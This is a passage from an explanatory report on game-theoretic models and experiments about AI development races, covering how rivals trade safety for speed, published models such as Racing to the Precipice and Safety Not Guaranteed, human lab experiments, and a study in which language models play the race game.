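This undermines the claim that a high disaster risk makes safe behaviour stable. In the previous section, an always-unsafe newcomer had less than one chance in 10^40 of taking over a safe population at this risk. By the same method, a newcomer that is unsafe in just two rounds has about a 99% chance. The safe population was protected by the model's assumption that a developer willing to cut corners would do so in every round.

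Fernández Domingos and Han found part of this problem in their own version of the race. Their fourth strategy starts unsafe and then copies its opponent, so against an always-safe player it is unsafe once and safe from then on. It wins by half a step at almost no risk. As a result, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three disaster risks they studied.

A conditionally safe rival is harder to cheat, at least early in the race. If a developer is unsafe for the first two rounds and then returns to safe play, its rival copies both moves one round later and draws level. They tie after 99 rounds, and the developer that cheated earns 50.6 per round, slightly less than the 51 it would have earned by staying safe. Reciprocity does restrain a brief burst of speed here, because the rival can catch up afterwards.

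So the developer should wait until near the end. If both developers are safe for 97 rounds and one is then unsafe twice, it reaches the target at the end of round 99. Its rival, which responds one round late, is still half a step short. The unsafe developer again earns about 100 per round, and there is no later round in which to punish it. A faster response would shrink the lead, but in this model a developer with even a tiny lead wins the whole prize, so only an immediate response would remove the incentive to be unsafe.

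### How a little cheating grows

If every developer were unsafe in only two rounds, each would lose little, earning 50.6 per round instead of 51. But a developer that expects this can win by being unsafe for slightly longer than the others. The table shows how the incentive changes as unsafe rounds become more common, still with s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.9. The figures are expected earnings per round, calculated here assuming each developer fixes its number of unsafe rounds in advance.

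| Unsafe rounds by each developer | Each earns if they stay level | One earns by adding two more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 100 |
| 20 | 45 | 88 |
| 40 | 35 | 67 |
| 60 | 17 | 28 |

At every stage, a developer that is unsafe slightly more often than its rival wins the whole prize for a small additional risk. The process ends only when both developers are unsafe all the time and earn 7.7 each. At this disaster risk, no developer would switch directly from always safe to always unsafe, but both can get there in small steps because each step benefits the developer that takes it. Shops in a price war act in a similar way, each charging a little less than the other until neither makes a profit.

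High disaster risk therefore protects much less than the compliance zone suggests. It deters a developer from being unsafe in every round when its rival is safe, but not from being slightly less safe than its rival.

An uncertain finish makes it harder to save the unsafe rounds for the end. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, the game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who has gone furthest at the end wins a prize of 100. At a disaster risk of 0.9, they find conditional safety is the only equilibrium among their four strategies, partly because only players who win or tie risk a disaster. Against an always-unsafe opponent, a conditionally safe player stays half a step behind and loses the prize, but earns 16.6 on average without any risk. An always-unsafe player would tie and expect only 6.8, because the shared prize would probably be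 destroyed.

But this is no longer an equilibrium if players can use a fifth strategy, which is to be safe for four rounds and then unsafe until the game ends. Against a conditionally safe opponent, this player is half a step ahead whenever the game stops. If it stops after round five, the player has made only one unsafe move in five, and the chance of a disaster is 18%. The risk grows if the game goes on, but the player's expected payoff over all possible lengths is about 64.5, compared with 59 for staying safe (calculated here from the paper's payoffs and stopping rule). Not knowing when the game will end reduces the gain from late cheating but does not remove it.

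The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the risk of disaster grows in proportion to the number of unsafe rounds. In a real project, skipping a few precautions, such as the final tests before a launch, might create most of the risk. In the running example, however, a developer with a safe rival would prefer to stay safe only if two unsafe rounds carried a risk of disaster of about 50% or more.

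## Is a race more dangerous when rivals are close or when one is far ahead?

There are plausible arguments for both answers. When rivals are close, a small reduction in safety can change who wins, so each has a strong reason to make one. When one is far ahead, it can be careful and still expect to win, but the follower will lose if it plays safe, so it has little to lose by taking risks. We can't tell which situation is more dangerous from the races in the last three sections, because both developers started level. In this section's models, one developer can be ahead.

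### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) puts the argument about close rivals into mathematical form. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then launches its technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

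A successful launch is worth 1 to the winner, while a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival launches successfully, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between the teams ("enmity" in the paper). At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with safety below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if

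(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.7, the follower's is 0.5 and the hostility is 0.8 (these numbers are invented). The highest safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to try to win is (0.7 − 0.5)/0.8 = 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. The leader's score is then 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. The follower could beat that with a safety just under 0.05, but winning would be worth no more to it than losing, which is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05. If the leader raised its safety to 0.35, the follower could win with a safety just under 0.15, and winning would be worth about twice as much as losing.

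The leader would also have won if both teams had been completely safe, so the race only raises the chance of disaster. Without that risk, the leader would have received 1 instead of an expected 0.25, and the follower 0.2 instead of 0.05.

When two teams are tied, neither has a lead it can give up to be safer. Whatever level of safety they share, either team gains by going slightly lower, so both end up with none and disaster is certain. Fear of the disaster doesn't stop them, because a team that lets a reckless rival win will probably suffer the disaster anyway.

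Greater hostility lowers the leader's safety for a given lead. In the example, halving the hostility to 0.4 would double the leader's safety to 0.5. More teams also make this race more dangerous, because they bring the top two closer together. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At a hostility of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

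Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it also makes it more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size. These results concern the number of firms and the money at stake, not the gap between leader and follower. Fernández Domingos and Han group the paper with Polborn's earlier *Competitive Development of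 Dangerous Technologies* (2025), among models in which competition can lead to risky deployment or too little spending on safety.

### What luck does to a lead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, the follower is even less safe than the leader, but this does no harm because the follower never wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. How much more likely depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

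The table compares the two versions at a hostility of 0.8. The last column was calculated for this report from the model's payoffs, by finding the pair of safety levels that are best replies to each other.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Chance of disaster without luck | Chance of disaster with luck (m = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 47% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 12% |

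Luck makes a close race much safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. When rivals are level, each does best by choosing a safety of 2/(e × m), which is 2/(0.8 × 5) = 0.5, if the other does the same. But luck makes a very unequal race more dangerous. At an advantage of 0.8, the leader is completely safe with or without luck, but luck lets the follower win about 22% of the time. The follower's safety is only 0.46, so more than half of its wins end in disaster.

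A close race is still the most dangerous kind in this example, although a level race and one with a lead of 0.2 are now almost equally dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which each side runs risky tests along the way, so the loser can cause a disaster too. The chance of disaster then rises further, partly because the loser is usually the less careful side and partly because each side gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

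### Why a follower gambles

A follower can also choose how much to rely on luck. Suppose it is two steps behind with one round left. If it plays safe, it gains one step and is certain to lose. A risky move gains four steps 20% of the time and nothing otherwise. That averages only 0.8 steps, but it gives the follower a 20% chance of winning. The leader does not need such a move, since it can win by playing safe.

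Economists call this a choice of variance, meaning how widely progress can differ from its average. In Anderson and Cabral's (2007) model, players can change the variance of their progress but not the average, and nobody can leave the race. In Liu's model, a risky move can change both, and a player can drop out at any time to avoid the cost of continuing. Only the player in front can make the final discovery, so a follower has to overtake before it can win.

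Liu finds that a follower who stays in always takes the risky move, however slow it is on average. If the risky move is no faster on average than the safe one, the leader plays safe. If it is somewhat faster, the leader also takes it when the follower is close to quitting, because a good result may drive the follower out permanently and the leader is so far ahead that a bad result does little harm.

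How far behind a follower will go on gambling depends on the size of the gamble. When the two moves are equally fast on average and money later is worth as much as money now, Liu's equations have a simple solution (worked out here). The follower quits once it is

σ × ln(C + √(C² − 1)) / √(2λ)

steps behind, where σ is the standard deviation of a year's risky progress and λ is the leader's chance of success per year. C stands for (φ + √(φ² + 8))/4, and φ is λ times the prize, divided by the yearly cost of research.

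Suppose that the prize is 100, research costs 5 a year and λ is 0.2. Then φ is 4, C is about 2.22 and the follower quits when it is 2.27σ steps behind. With a standard deviation of one step, it stays in the race until it is 2.27 steps behind. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it quits when it is 0.023 steps behind. As the variance approaches zero, the lead needed to decide the race does too, so a small lead is again enough to preempt the follower. Doubling the prize to 200 would increase the lead needed to 3.3σ steps.

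Nothing in this model can cause a disaster. The follower risks only its own progress, so the model explains why the follower gambles but does not show that its gambling endangers anyone else.

### When the gamble endangers everyone

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) combines the gamble with a shared disaster. Two states learn about a technology over time and can see each other's progress. In each round, each state either deploys the technology or waits to understand it better. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses and 0 if it wins. A state with more knowledge can deploy a more powerful version of the technology, or an older one that it has learned to handle safely.

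The example below uses settings close to those behind one of the paper's charts. A state at the lowest of three levels of knowledge has only a crude version of the technology, which in each attempt has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. A state at the middle level can deploy an equally powerful version with a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. It could also deploy a stronger version with a 14% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster, but in this example it never wants to. At the top level, the technology is safe and certain to win. Each state has a 1% chance per round of moving up a level. If both states deploy equally powerful versions, chance decides who tries first.

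The table gives the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster, calculated here for the safest equilibrium. In the first column of results, the leader is at the middle level and the follower at the lowest. In the second, both are at the middle level.

| Hostility, e | One state is behind | The states are level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

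When hostility (e) is 0.1, both states wait for the safe version. Level rivals stop waiting when e is above about 0.14. A state that waits has an even chance of losing, for an average loss of e/2. Deploying the cautious version ends the race 14% of the time and adds a 1% chance of disaster, so it is worthwhile once 0.14 × e/2 exceeds 0.01. At e = 0.15, a leader still waits because its rival is less of a threat. The follower has about an even chance of catching up before the leader reaches the top level, at which point the states are level and stop waiting, so the unequal race is half as dangerous as the level one.

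At a hostility of 0.5, the leader deploys its cautious version and the follower waits, because it expects −0.52 from waiting and −0.65 from deploying in every round. At 0.9, losing is almost as bad as a disaster, so the follower deploys, expecting −0.84 rather than the −0.88 it would get by waiting. Each round then has an 11.2% chance of disaster and a 14.9% chance that somebody wins. Those odds alone would make the overall risk of disaster 43%, but one state may master the technology in time, which lowers the risk to 41%.

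If this follower caught up, the danger would fall by more than four fifths, because it could then compete using a version of the technology that it understood. Stafford and colleagues call such a follower a capable but frustrated laggard. They find that the laggard is dangerous only if hostility is high and its crude technology has a reasonable chance of ending the race. If its technology hardly works, the follower gives up, and the race then becomes more dangerous as the follower catches up.

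Making the technology safer can backfire in this model. In another of the paper's examples, hostility is 0.3 and the states learn faster. If deploying the newest version has a 16% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it straight away and the overall risk is about 17%. If the chance is 25%, neither deploys anything while one is behind. The follower has a 43% chance of catching up before the leader reaches the top level, and a level race has a 9% risk, so the overall risk is only about 4%. (The overall figures are calculated here from the paper's settings.)

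### What if rivals know each other's capabilities?

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. In 2013 they thought that AI research came close to the last case, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

The table gives the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated here from the paper's formulas. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so a higher µ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners.

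| Range of capability, µ | Hostility, e | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions. Such a team can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only add risk to a race it was going to win anyway.

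It is less clear whether teams should learn about each other's capabilities, because this knowledge makes a close race more dangerous and an unequal one safer. If each of two teams knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where e is hostility. With a hostility of 0.8, a leader with a capability of 0.7 chooses 0.39. It would choose only 0.25 if it knew that its rival had a capability of 0.5, but 0.75 if it knew that its rival had 0.1.

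When µ is large, secrecy is better on balance. Teams that know just their own capability take risks only if they are weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. As µ grows, this becomes rare much faster than close races do. For the same reason, extra teams can reduce the danger under secrecy. With µ = 5 and a hostility of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

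Luck can change whether openness or secrecy is more dangerous. With µ = 1.44 and a hostility of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. They conclude that openness is better early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy is better near the end, when a small advantage is likely to decide the race. They treat m as fixed within each race, so this advice comes from comparing separate races rather than following one through its stages.

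### Which assumptions decide the answer?

A race is more dangerous when rivals are close if the leader is almost sure to win and only the winner can cause a disaster. It is more dangerous when one rival is far ahead if the follower can launch a risky technology before the race ends and would lose nearly everything by coming second.

The danger also depends on who suffers from the disaster. In a variation of Armstrong and colleagues' model worked out for this report, a disaster ruins only the team that caused it, and the loser still gets 1 − e. The follower would then leave the leader alone as long as 1 − e ≥ s − Δ, so the leader could keep a safety of up to Δ + 1 − e. At a hostility of 0.8, level rivals would keep a safety of 0.2 instead of 0, because losing is worth 0.2 and neither would accept a lower chance of success. This floor disappears when the disaster ruins both teams, because a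 reckless rival then makes losing worse too. In Tan's *The Suicide Region*, a state can likewise lose more than it has invested. Tan uses this to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment despite the risk of catastrophe, when standard investment theory predicts that they would wait.

Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in close and unequal races even when a disaster harms mainly the state that deployed the technology. The risk of harming itself therefore doesn't stop a desperate follower from gambling, though other states are largely spared the result. The leader also has one less reason to hurry, because it doesn't need to end the race before the follower causes a catastrophe that harms them both.

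How much a follower keeps if it gives up matters most when one rival is clearly ahead. In the example based on *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reducing hostility from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the risk of an unequal race from 41% to 7% but does not change the risk of a level race. Sharing the prize would have a similar effect, since Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that it works like lower hostility. The leader could also share its technology. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, argue that such a bargain can hold because the follower could resume racing if the leader broke it. When the rewards are high, however, they find that rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

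Finally, both arguments assume that rivals know roughly where they stand. A leader can't respond to a close rival it doesn't know about, and a follower has no reason to gamble if it thinks it is ahead. Rivals can also act on a gap that doesn't exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force came to believe in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, after Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress. The United States responded by rapidly building up its own missile force. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 of the missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

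## What do people and language models do when they play such races?

In laboratory races, people who fall behind tend to keep competing when theory predicts they will give up. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers, in which the leader makes more effort than the follower and both ease off as the gap widens. The prize went to the first player to win ten rounds. Leaders invested no more than followers unless the follower was far behind, and the race did not become more like a monopoly as the gap grew. Players who were level invested more near the finish, as the model predicts, but the model may not explain this, because players in general invested more the further they had got.

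Zizzo's players had limited budgets, so a player who spent little may have been saving for later rounds. Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, avoided this problem by letting players spend far more than theory recommends. Each of their 108 students played 20 contests, with a new opponent each time. The first player to win two rounds won a prize of 100. In the simplest version, both players paid their bids in every round, and a player's chance of winning the round was their share of the total bid.

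If such a contest goes to a third round, each player should bid 25 for an even chance of winning 100, so reaching that round is worth 25 (50 minus the bid). In the second round, the leader gains 75 by winning (100 instead of 25), while the follower gains only 25. By the model's equations, both players should bid 16.4 in the first round, and then the leader should bid 14.1 and the follower 4.7 in the second.

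Leaders bid more than followers in the second round, by 37.0 to 28.1 in one version of the contest and 28.5 to 23.5 in another. But followers raised their bids instead of cutting them. In the simplest version, 61% of contests ended after two rounds, compared with a predicted 75%, and the two players together spent about 122 on a prize of 100. In a third version, with more luck, the leader has no extra reason to try in theory, and leaders and followers bid about the same. Mago and colleagues conclude that leaders were responding to incentives and not to a boost in confidence.

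The design of the contest also mattered in later experiments. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, gave some players a head start. Effort was highest when players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers, much as Harris and Vickers predict, and players who started behind won less often. Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, compared a series of small prizes with one large prize that depended partly on past performance. With small prizes, players who were behind tried harder than leaders who had initially made the same effort, which they call a revenge effect. With one large prize, they found an intimidation effect instead.

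### A race with a risk of disaster

In those experiments, trying harder cost money but could not cause a disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han added that risk. They recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose between options labelled safe and unsafe. A safe choice moved the player one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The round payoffs were the same as in the running example, so an unsafe choice always earned more in that round.

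The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner or tied player could then suffer a disaster and lose everything earned in the race. As in the model of Han and colleagues, the risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe move. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment (the version of the game that the pair played). The screen showed both players' moves, progress, earnings and current risk.

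Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a test of the rules five times. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices made from the second round onward by 338 people in 172 pairs.

### What the researchers predicted

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not present a pattern they found later as one they had predicted. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people who were generally more willing to take risks to make more unsafe choices, especially at the higher risk. To measure this willingness, they had each participant pick one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70.

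Neither prediction held. People chose the unsafe option 55.8% of the time in the 60% treatment and 56.4% in the 90% treatment. A large effect is unlikely, since a rough calculation from the reported effect size, treating participants as independent, puts the true difference within about six percentage points either way. People's choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour in the race either.

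The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing that people did not behave as their first model predicted. In this treatment, people chose unsafe 64.0% of the time, about eight percentage points more often than in the other two. One chart caption in the paper reverses this comparison. The difference is barely significant at the 5% level, with p-values of about 0.049, but the test treats the two members of a pair as independent, although they react to each other. The difference is not significant in a regression that accounts for this dependence and for age, sex and nationality.

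The three groups also differed in who took part and when. The researchers ran the 60% treatment in June and July 2024, the 90% treatment between August and October, and the 10% treatment after that. South Africans made up 23% of the 60% group, 43% of the 90% group and 69% of the 10% group. The evidence that people respond to the level of risk is therefore weak.

### What they found afterwards

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. These exploratory results are hypotheses for a new experiment to test, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

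The clearest one concerns the opponent's last move. In the fullest regression, its coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), so an unsafe move by the opponent multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by e^0.607, or about 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would then do so about 65% of the time. This estimate applies to a player who was safe in the previous round. For one who was unsafe, the coefficient is higher, at about 1.0, but the difference is only marginally significant.

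In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own overall tendency to be unsafe, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). However, people were paired at random, so those with similar habits were no more likely to be paired together. If both members of a pair were often unsafe, they had probably influenced each other, and this regression counts some of that influence as part of the pair's overall tendency. The true effect may lie between the two estimates.

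The first choice matters less. People whose first move was unsafe were somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later (coefficient 0.291, p below 0.05), but the coefficient drops to 0.217 and is only marginally significant once the regression includes recent moves and race position.

The evidence that race position drives unsafe choices is less clear than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, suggests. The effect of being ahead depends on what both players did in the previous round. The table shows the sums of the relevant coefficients from the fullest regression. A negative number means that players were less likely to choose unsafe the further ahead they were, and more likely the further behind.

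| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both were safe | −0.296 |
| Only the opponent was unsafe | −0.078 |
| Only the player was unsafe | +0.170 |
| Both were unsafe | +0.205 |

Players who fall behind play unsafe more often mainly when both players have just played safe, and even then the association is barely significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant if the regression leaves out the first choice. After their own unsafe move, which was the more common case, players who fall behind play unsafe less often. A simpler regression with a single effect for all four combinations of the players' last moves estimates that effect at 0.065, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

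These estimates could hide a real fear of falling behind. A player gets one step ahead in this game only by making two more unsafe moves than the opponent, so the players in front are often those who prefer unsafe moves. This makes being ahead seem to encourage unsafe play more than it does. The researchers warn that the regressions show associations, not causes. The regressions also leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

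*Humans Are More Diverse* repeats the main regression on the same data and gets coefficients within 0.002 of the originals. This confirms the calculation, but only a new group of participants could show whether the pattern recurs.

### Did people behave as theory predicts?

With this game's payoffs, each of the three treatments falls in a different zone. The table shows a player's expected total earnings over nine rounds, the average game length.

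| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that two players who are always safe earn more than two who are always unsafe if the maximum risk is above about 0.13. We calculated the selection threshold by adding up each strategy's earnings against the two possible opponents. Always being safe earns 59 + 5.4 = 64.4, and always being unsafe earns (1 − p_r) × (121.6 + 68). These totals are equal at a risk p_r of about 0.66.

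Both thresholds are lower than those in a short race with s = 1.5, which are 0.33 and 0.78. In the experiment, the game lasts the same time however fast the players go, so unsafe players do not get the prize sooner.

If people could only be always safe or always unsafe, imitation would therefore favour unsafe play at 10% and 60% and safe play at 90%. Unsafe play should then fall sharply between 60% and 90%, but the subjects' behaviour did not change over that range, and any fall came between 10% and 60%.

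But people could mix the two options, and then even the 90% treatment gives them a reason to be unsafe occasionally. A player who is unsafe in one round against an always-safe opponent wins by half a step. In the 90% treatment, the average risk of a disaster is then only about 12%, and the player can expect about 97, compared with 59 for staying safe. (These figures and those in the next paragraph are worked out here.)

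Always being safe would also have been a poor strategy against the opponents people actually met. Suppose an opponent chooses unsafe 56% of the time, independently in each round. An always-safe player then almost never wins or ties, and can expect to earn about 7 in total. An always-unsafe player nearly always wins and can expect to earn about 12, even at a maximum risk of 90%. Real opponents varied more, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why someone who wanted to earn money in the 90% treatment might have been unsafe in some rounds, whatever they thought of the danger.

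### The player who starts unsafe and then copies

Fernández Domingos and Han noticed that many people acted unsafely in the first round and then responded to their opponent, so they added a player to their model who starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. They call this player "conditionally antisocial safe".

This player's behaviour depends heavily on its opponent. It needs only one unsafe move to beat an always-safe opponent. Against an always-unsafe opponent, or another player like itself, both players are unsafe in every round and tie. Against a conditionally safe opponent, it is unsafe in odd rounds and the opponent is unsafe in even rounds, so it is half a step ahead after every odd round and level after every even one. Under the experiment's stopping rule, it wins 56% of these races and ties the rest (calculated for this report).

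With strong selection, the four-strategy model predicts much more extreme behaviour than people showed. At the reference setting in *Humans Are More Diverse*, it predicts that 99.2% of all choices would be unsafe at a risk of 10%, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. At 60%, the most common strategy is to start unsafe and then copy the other player. Players who use it mostly meet each other, so they almost always play unsafe.

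The model comes close to the human data only with the weak selection and frequent random choices described earlier. With those settings, a player copies somebody who earns 50 more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for somebody who earns the same.

A model with so much noise would come fairly close to the data whatever the payoffs were. If selection had no effect and all four strategies were equally common, exactly half of all choices would be unsafe. This is because the strategies form two pairs of opposites. Always safe is paired with always unsafe, and starting safe and then copying is paired with starting unsafe and then copying. People's rates of unsafe choices, between 56% and 64%, are not far from half. The fit therefore gives only limited support to the idea that the strategies spread because they earn more. The researchers also chose the fourth strategy after seeing the data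 it helps to explain.

The strategy is still a useful addition because it shows how a race can start badly even if nobody is committed to being unsafe. Two players who use it both start unsafe and copy each other, so they stay unsafe, even though they would stay safe if both were ever safe in the same round.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* replaces the human players with language models. The two researchers behind the human experiment co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent test of their work. In each round, the model received a prompt with the round number, the maximum risk, both players' progress and the previous moves. It then chose safe or unsafe, and a separate program calculated the results. The same model played both sides, but it made each side's choice without seeing the other's choice for that round.

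The table gives the share of unsafe choices for the five models with published rates in every treatment. Each model's figure for each treatment comes from ten races. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | Risk 10% | Risk 60% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
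| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The three Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, though none showed the sudden change that theory predicts between 60% and 90% risk. The two OpenAI models responded little or not at all to the risk. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human rates, but the similarity is superficial, because the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a person's next choice and had little to do with GPT-5.4-nano's.

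Two larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, were unsafe in 22% and 33% of the first five rounds. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at a risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Its 33% is an average over the three treatments, so it must have been safe nearly all the time at 60% too. This is the better choice for two players who act alike, because two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones at 10% and much less at 60% and 90%. But the model only played against a copy of itself, so we can't tell from this result whether it would stay safe against an unsafe rival.

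The paper's main claim is that people are more varied than any of these models. It sorts the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven groups of similar sequences. People appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. But the comparison is uneven, because it sets 340 different people, each playing once, against one model playing 60 times with the same instructions. One person who played 60 times might also look repetitive. People were also more likely to fill every group because there were more than five times as many human sequences as sequences from any one model. The result does establish that running one model many times is a poor substitute for a varied group of people.

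### How much depends on the prompt?

The models' behaviour depended heavily on how the prompt described the player's attitude to risk. It described each company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. In the seven models that received all six descriptions, unsafe play was 51 to 98 percentage points higher with the least cautious description than with the most cautious. Among people, the gamble they chose before the race was almost unrelated to their later unsafe play (a correlation of −0.015). But the gamble measures an attitude a person already has, while the description is in effect an instruction about how to play.

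It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested this in detail with only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the players' positions only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. A larger model might do much better, so these scores may not apply to the other seven.

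Changes in wording that should have made no difference also affected Qwen's choices. In one test, the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same game as eight different stories. Six of the stories produced different behaviour from a plain description of the game when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. In a separate test, unsafe play went from 52% to 61% when the prompt spelled out the immediate consequences of each choice, although the margins of error overlap. A rate of unsafe play therefore applies to a particular model with a particular prompt, and is weak evidence of how safely that model would behave elsewhere.

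### Races with three to five models

The same study had three, four or five copies of a model race each other. In theory, more racers should make unsafe play more attractive. We calculated the selection thresholds in the table by adding up the payoffs of always-safe and always-unsafe players over every possible mix of the two in a group. The last two columns show how often the models played unsafely when the maximum risk was 90%.

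| Players | Selection threshold | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 13% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 29% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 24% | 85% |

At a risk of 90%, theory favours safe play with three players but unsafe play with four, because the fourth player raises the threshold above 90%. GPT-5-nano did play unsafe more often with four players than with three. But its unsafe play also rose at a risk of 60%, from 18% to 30%, where theory favours unsafe play with three players as well. GPT-5.4-nano's play hardly changed when the fourth player joined. Neither result gives much support to the theory.

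A fair test would also have to hold other things constant, because adding a player makes the prompt longer and leaves each company a smaller share of the market. With five players who are all safe, each gets 0.8 from the market in a round and pays 1 for safety, so each loses money even before anyone falls behind. The study has only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of players, and no matching races with two players.

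The effect of position in these races also depends on the prompt. When the prompt did not describe the executive, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time in the lead and 33% of the time in last place, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt described an executive who was very willing to take risks, it was unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). *Humans Are More Diverse* suggests that a copy that has often been unsafe is more likely to be in the lead and also more likely to be unsafe again, which could explain the higher rate in the lead even if being ahead does not itself encourage risk.

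The human experiment has the same problem, because its players could get ahead only by being unsafe. A new experiment could avoid this by giving randomly chosen players a head start, as patent-race experiments can, and comparing the next choices of players who start ahead and players who start behind.

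## How much does being first pay in real races, and do leads last?

Being first brings an advantage in real races, but the runner-up usually gets a much larger share of the reward than in the models, and many early leaders lose their lead. The best evidence on rewards comes from science, where researchers can sometimes compare two teams that finished the same project a few weeks or months apart. Evidence on whether leads last comes mainly from consumer markets and, more recently, from AI.

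### What second place is worth in science

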